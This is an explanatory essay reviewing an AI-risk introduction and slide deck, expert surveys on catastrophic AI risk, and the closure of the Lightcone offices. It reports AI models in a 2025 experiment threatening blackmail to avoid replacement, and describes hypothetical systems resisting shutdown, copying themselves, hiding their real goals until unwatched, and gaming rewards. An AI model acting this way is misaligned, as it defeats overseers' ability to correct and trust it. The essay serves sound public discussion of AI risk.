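In early 2023, the "About" page of MAISI's website had a six-paragraph introduction to AI risk. Kraus shared the text on the EA Forum for people who wanted a short pitch, and he invited criticism, but nobody commented. He made much the same case at far greater length in his slide deck and gave more reasons to doubt it there.

### The six paragraphs

Kraus asked whether AI will really cause a catastrophe and answered "Hopefully not!" He started with the ways AI was already improving healthcare, translation and car safety. He then turned to misuse, which is the easiest danger to accept because it requires no assumptions about what goals AI systems might have. People could use AI to build weapons, spread fake news or strengthen oppressive governments.

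The third paragraph is about AI systems that seek power over humans, an idea Kraus labelled "more speculative". Future systems might make sophisticated plans and understand the world well enough to anticipate obstacles. Such a system might gather resources or resist being shut down, because both would help with some of the goals its designers might give it. Kraus linked to DeepMind's research on two reasons this could be hard to prevent. In specification gaming, a system satisfies its literal instructions without doing what the designers wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, it learns a goal that works in training but is wrong in a new situation.

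Kraus then explained why such a system might succeed. Meta's Cicero had reached human-level performance in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances, so a more advanced system might be able to manipulate people. Codex could write computer code, and WebGPT and ACT-1 could take actions on the internet, so a future system might also be very good at hacking. It could steal money and use it to buy computing power to run more copies of itself.

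This is the weakest step. Cicero negotiated within the rules of a game, and the other examples were separate systems with different skills. The danger Kraus described would require a single system that combines these abilities and has a reason to use them against people.

Kraus admitted in the fifth paragraph that maybe none of this would happen, and gave the results of a survey of AI experts. In the last paragraph, Kraus called the speed of AI research perhaps the biggest problem, since people might have little time to react once AI started causing serious trouble.

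Some of this is less speculative now. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the speed of AI development. In a comment published with it, the computer scientist Dawn Song wrote that AI agents can now find and exploit real software vulnerabilities. There is also some evidence on whether models would resist being replaced. In 2025, Anthropic gave models from several developers access to email at a fictional company, where they learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic had deliberately left them few other options and knew of no similar case in real use. The experiment therefore shows that models can choose blackmail, but not how often they would.

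### The 299-slide version

Kraus opened the deck by telling his audience to be sceptical, break claims into smaller ones and look for counterarguments. He then discussed why companies might build dangerous systems even if they knew about the risk, a topic the website hardly covers.

Kraus's most basic claim, which he called "Problem #0", is that future AI could be very powerful. Human brains can't grow much, but developers can keep adding computing power to a machine. Machines are also easy to copy. Kraus estimated that copying his own intelligence takes about 23 years, whereas a cluster of chips can copy LLaMA, a language model from Meta, in an afternoon.

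Another problem is that AI might advance extremely quickly, leaving less time for safety research and for institutions to apply the results. Kraus thought policymakers were already behind, and showed the median ages of members of the US House and Senate (about 58 and 65). Age is weak evidence of this, since lawmakers of any age can have well-informed staff or ignore the subject.

Competition makes the shortage of time worse. Making a system safer can cost money, delay its release or reduce its performance, and Kraus called these drawbacks the "alignment tax". A company that accepts them may fall behind one that doesn't. Even if a cautious company builds a dangerous system and decides not to release it, a less cautious one might cause a catastrophe six months later. Kraus suggested that developers might have to pass safety tests, but enforcing this could eventually require surveillance and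 international cooperation. He also conceded that a careful company might sometimes need to compete to stay ahead of careless ones, which makes it hard to tell when competing is justified.

*Pacing the Frontier* describes similar pressure, since no company or country wants to slow down alone. The employees who signed it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. Their signatures show that many people in the industry share this worry, but not that a catastrophe is likely.

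The deck then covers AI goals that fail to capture human values. Developers write code that searches through many possible programs and keeps those that score well, rather than writing a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. In Kraus's example, the boat-racing game CoastRunners, researchers wanted an AI player to win the race but rewarded it for points, and it learned to go round in circles hitting targets. Kraus acknowledged that this was a toy problem and easy to fix, but thought similar mistakes might be harder to notice when systems do more complex work.

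Kraus showed why a harmless-sounding goal could lead to power-seeking by asking his audience to imagine wanting only to make as much toothpaste as possible. Money, factories and staying switched on would all help. A system that understood its situation might also behave well until it had a chance to pursue its real goal. Kraus joked that an engineer checking for this would have to look through "giant inscrutable arrays of floating-point numbers".

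In the deck's "production web" scenario, companies automate engineering and management, then trade mostly with each other and try to maximise production. They gradually use up or contaminate farmland, drinking water and oxygen. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The scenario doesn't need a deceptive system, which makes it a useful addition to the website's story about a scheming hacker, because someone who finds that story implausible might still worry about badly directed competition.

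### Counterarguments and Carlsmith's estimate

Kraus listed about a dozen counterarguments he considered reasonable. For example, gaining absolute power seems hard without a large advantage in intelligence, and self-improvement may be difficult for an AI system. Several powerful systems might keep each other in check. The world could also change a great deal before AI reaches the extreme abilities that many of the arguments assume.

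Other counterarguments are that many people seem to support not building AGI, and that humanity hasn't tried very hard to solve these problems yet. Elsewhere in the deck, Kraus used the same lack of effort as a reason for alarm, writing that humanity was "dropping the ball" and had only about 300 AGI alignment researchers. If few people have tried, the lack of a solution is weaker evidence that the problem is very hard, but someone still has to do the work.

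The field has grown since then. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety, and about 500 more on governance and other non-technical work. The figure of 600 is more comparable to Kraus's 300, although technical AI safety is a broader category than AGI alignment.

Kraus also warned about long chains of reasoning with fuzzy concepts. A good example in the deck is the six premises from Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. They concern "APS" systems, which have advanced capabilities, can make and carry out plans, and understand their strategic position. In 2021, Carlsmith estimated the probability that each premise would hold by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true.

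| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in harmful ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
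| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%, but it depends heavily on a few judgements. Someone who gave the third premise 80% instead of 40%, and agreed with the rest, would get about 10%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022. The calculation is most useful for finding where two people disagree, which makes it a good exercise for a student group.

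### What the surveys show

Kraus reported both on the website and in the deck that 48% of respondents to a 2022 survey gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome about as bad as the death of all humans, while 25% gave it no chance. He added only in the deck that 738 of about 4,271 people had replied and that 559 had answered this question. He also warned about response bias. The website should have included at least the response rate, because a visitor could easily take 48% as the view of AI experts in general.

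Both versions leave out an important condition. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), respondents had to assume, even if they doubted it, that machines would at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Respondents' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, while the mean was 14% because some gave much higher numbers. On average, they put the chance of good outcomes at 50% and bad ones at 31%. Kraus told the deck's audience that researchers also see a substantial chance of extremely good outcomes.

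People answered less consistently when asked more directly about extinction. One group gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Another group gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that this would happen because humans couldn't control AI, even though that is only one of the ways it could happen and so can't be more likely. The mismatch may be because the two questions went to different random groups, but it is still a good reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

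The low response rate is a smaller problem than it looks. Only 15% of the people contacted took the 2023 survey, but Katja Grace, who led the surveys, defends it in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She notes that the invitation described the topic just as the future of AI progress, and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so the result probably didn't come from worried people being more likely to respond. The forecasts may still be inaccurate, and Grace treats them as rough guesses.

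The 2023 survey is the newest in this series with published results. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues, instead of two. Between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on the question. IFLScience quotes a passage from the study that gives 38% for the "extremely bad" question, which Kraus had cited. The comparable number therefore fell from 48% to 38% in a year, and someone updating the MAISI page should use 38% rather than 51%. Adding venues probably doesn't explain the fall, since researchers from the old and new venues had similar opinions.

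Over the same year, the researchers' forecasts moved in the direction Kraus feared. They gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and described the results as "coming soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 answers as its human comparison. It gave one of the extinction questions to 241 language models from 33 developers, and the median answer was 10%. The models' answers varied far less than the human experts' did, but the models were trained on much of the same text, so their answers don't count as 241 independent opinions.

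Other recent surveys are harder to compare. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes one in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This was a policy question, and someone could support a slowdown because of job losses or cyberattacks. In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Most of them had chosen to work on the problem, so their answers can't show what AI researchers as a whole think.

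### Icebreakers

Kraus noticed that students at general university group meetings, where they might watch a video and discuss it, often missed chances to socialise at the start and end. He thought some felt uncomfortable introducing themselves to strangers.

Kraus posted the "Big list of icebreaker questions" on the EA Forum as JakubK. Almost none of the questions were his own. He sorted them by how much trust they required, and generally opposed using the high-trust ones unless many participants were already close friends. Many of his source lists included questions about sex, gender and attractiveness, but he left these out because they seemed inappropriate for a university group.

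Kraus suggested that the organiser invite everyone to chat for a few minutes with someone nearby, ideally a person they didn't know well. A slide would show a few optional questions. Each pair would then have something to talk about after the meeting. This is easy to try and lets shy people ignore the questions, though an organiser still has to watch for anyone sitting alone.

He had also removed many thought experiments because they seemed boring for people who lean towards utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing. This makes sense for some effective altruism groups, but the same thought experiments might be new to an AI safety club full of computer science students and start a good conversation.

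The post had 29 karma and one comment, from a reader who thought it had probably saved them 0.2 to 2 hours over the next few weeks, plus some stress. Nobody reported whether students talked to each other more.

### The Lightcone offices

In March 2023, Kraus commented on a much more expensive attempt to bring people together, a Berkeley workspace for people in AI safety, effective altruism and the rationality community that had grown up around LessWrong. Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, was closing the workspace. It had opened in August 2021, and an estimated 500 to 600 people had used it.

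Kraus wondered whether cost had anything to do with the decision. The offices might have been somewhat good and still not worth the money. He thought people sometimes assume that anything affecting existential risk must be either extremely good or extremely bad, so they should be willing to spend huge amounts on anything that seems good at all. He also wanted to count the good effects of community-building alongside the bad ones, and to avoid judging all community-building alike.

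Kraus put the cost of the Lightcone Offices at about $2.22 million a year, apparently because he counted a yearly figure for staff time as a monthly one. The estimates in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* come to about $1.4 million a year, based on $110,000 a month for rent, food and contractors and $75,000 a year for staff time. His point still holds at the lower figure. Over 100 people had more or less permanent access, so the offices cost up to $14,000 a year per person.

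The organisers were more worried about harm. Oliver Habryka, who ran Lightcone, had assumed the surrounding community was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He had doubted this for a while, and his trust fell further after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism. He also thought people worried about AI had helped start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had probably sped up progress towards AGI. Money mattered to him mainly because he couldn't justify spending so much on something that might be harmful.

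His colleague Ben Pace had more practical complaints. Running a second location took a lot of time, and few new projects came out of the office except among people who had already worked together. Pace also thought more newcomers were looking for an interesting, well-paid job rather than trying to do what was right.

Some of these worries apply to Kraus's own work. Habryka suspected that talking about AI alignment had mostly made people more excited about AGI and more eager to race towards it. If so, an introduction like MAISI's could do harm even if everything in it were true. In the deck's career slides, Kraus warned students about harmful jobs, but the six paragraphs have no such warning.

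Pace's experience supports Kraus's request to count the good effects. Before the closure, he interviewed the leaders of three organisations based at the office and 13 other people who worked there. He learned of several new benefits and came away more hopeful about building something similar.

Lightcone went on to build Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley. When a reader asked how this fitted with the reasons for closing the offices, the team replied that Lighthaven charges for most things and mainly hosts events and programmes. Only about 10 to 20 people, including Lightcone's staff, work there permanently. The team had come to regret supporting that community so broadly, but still thought meeting in person was important.
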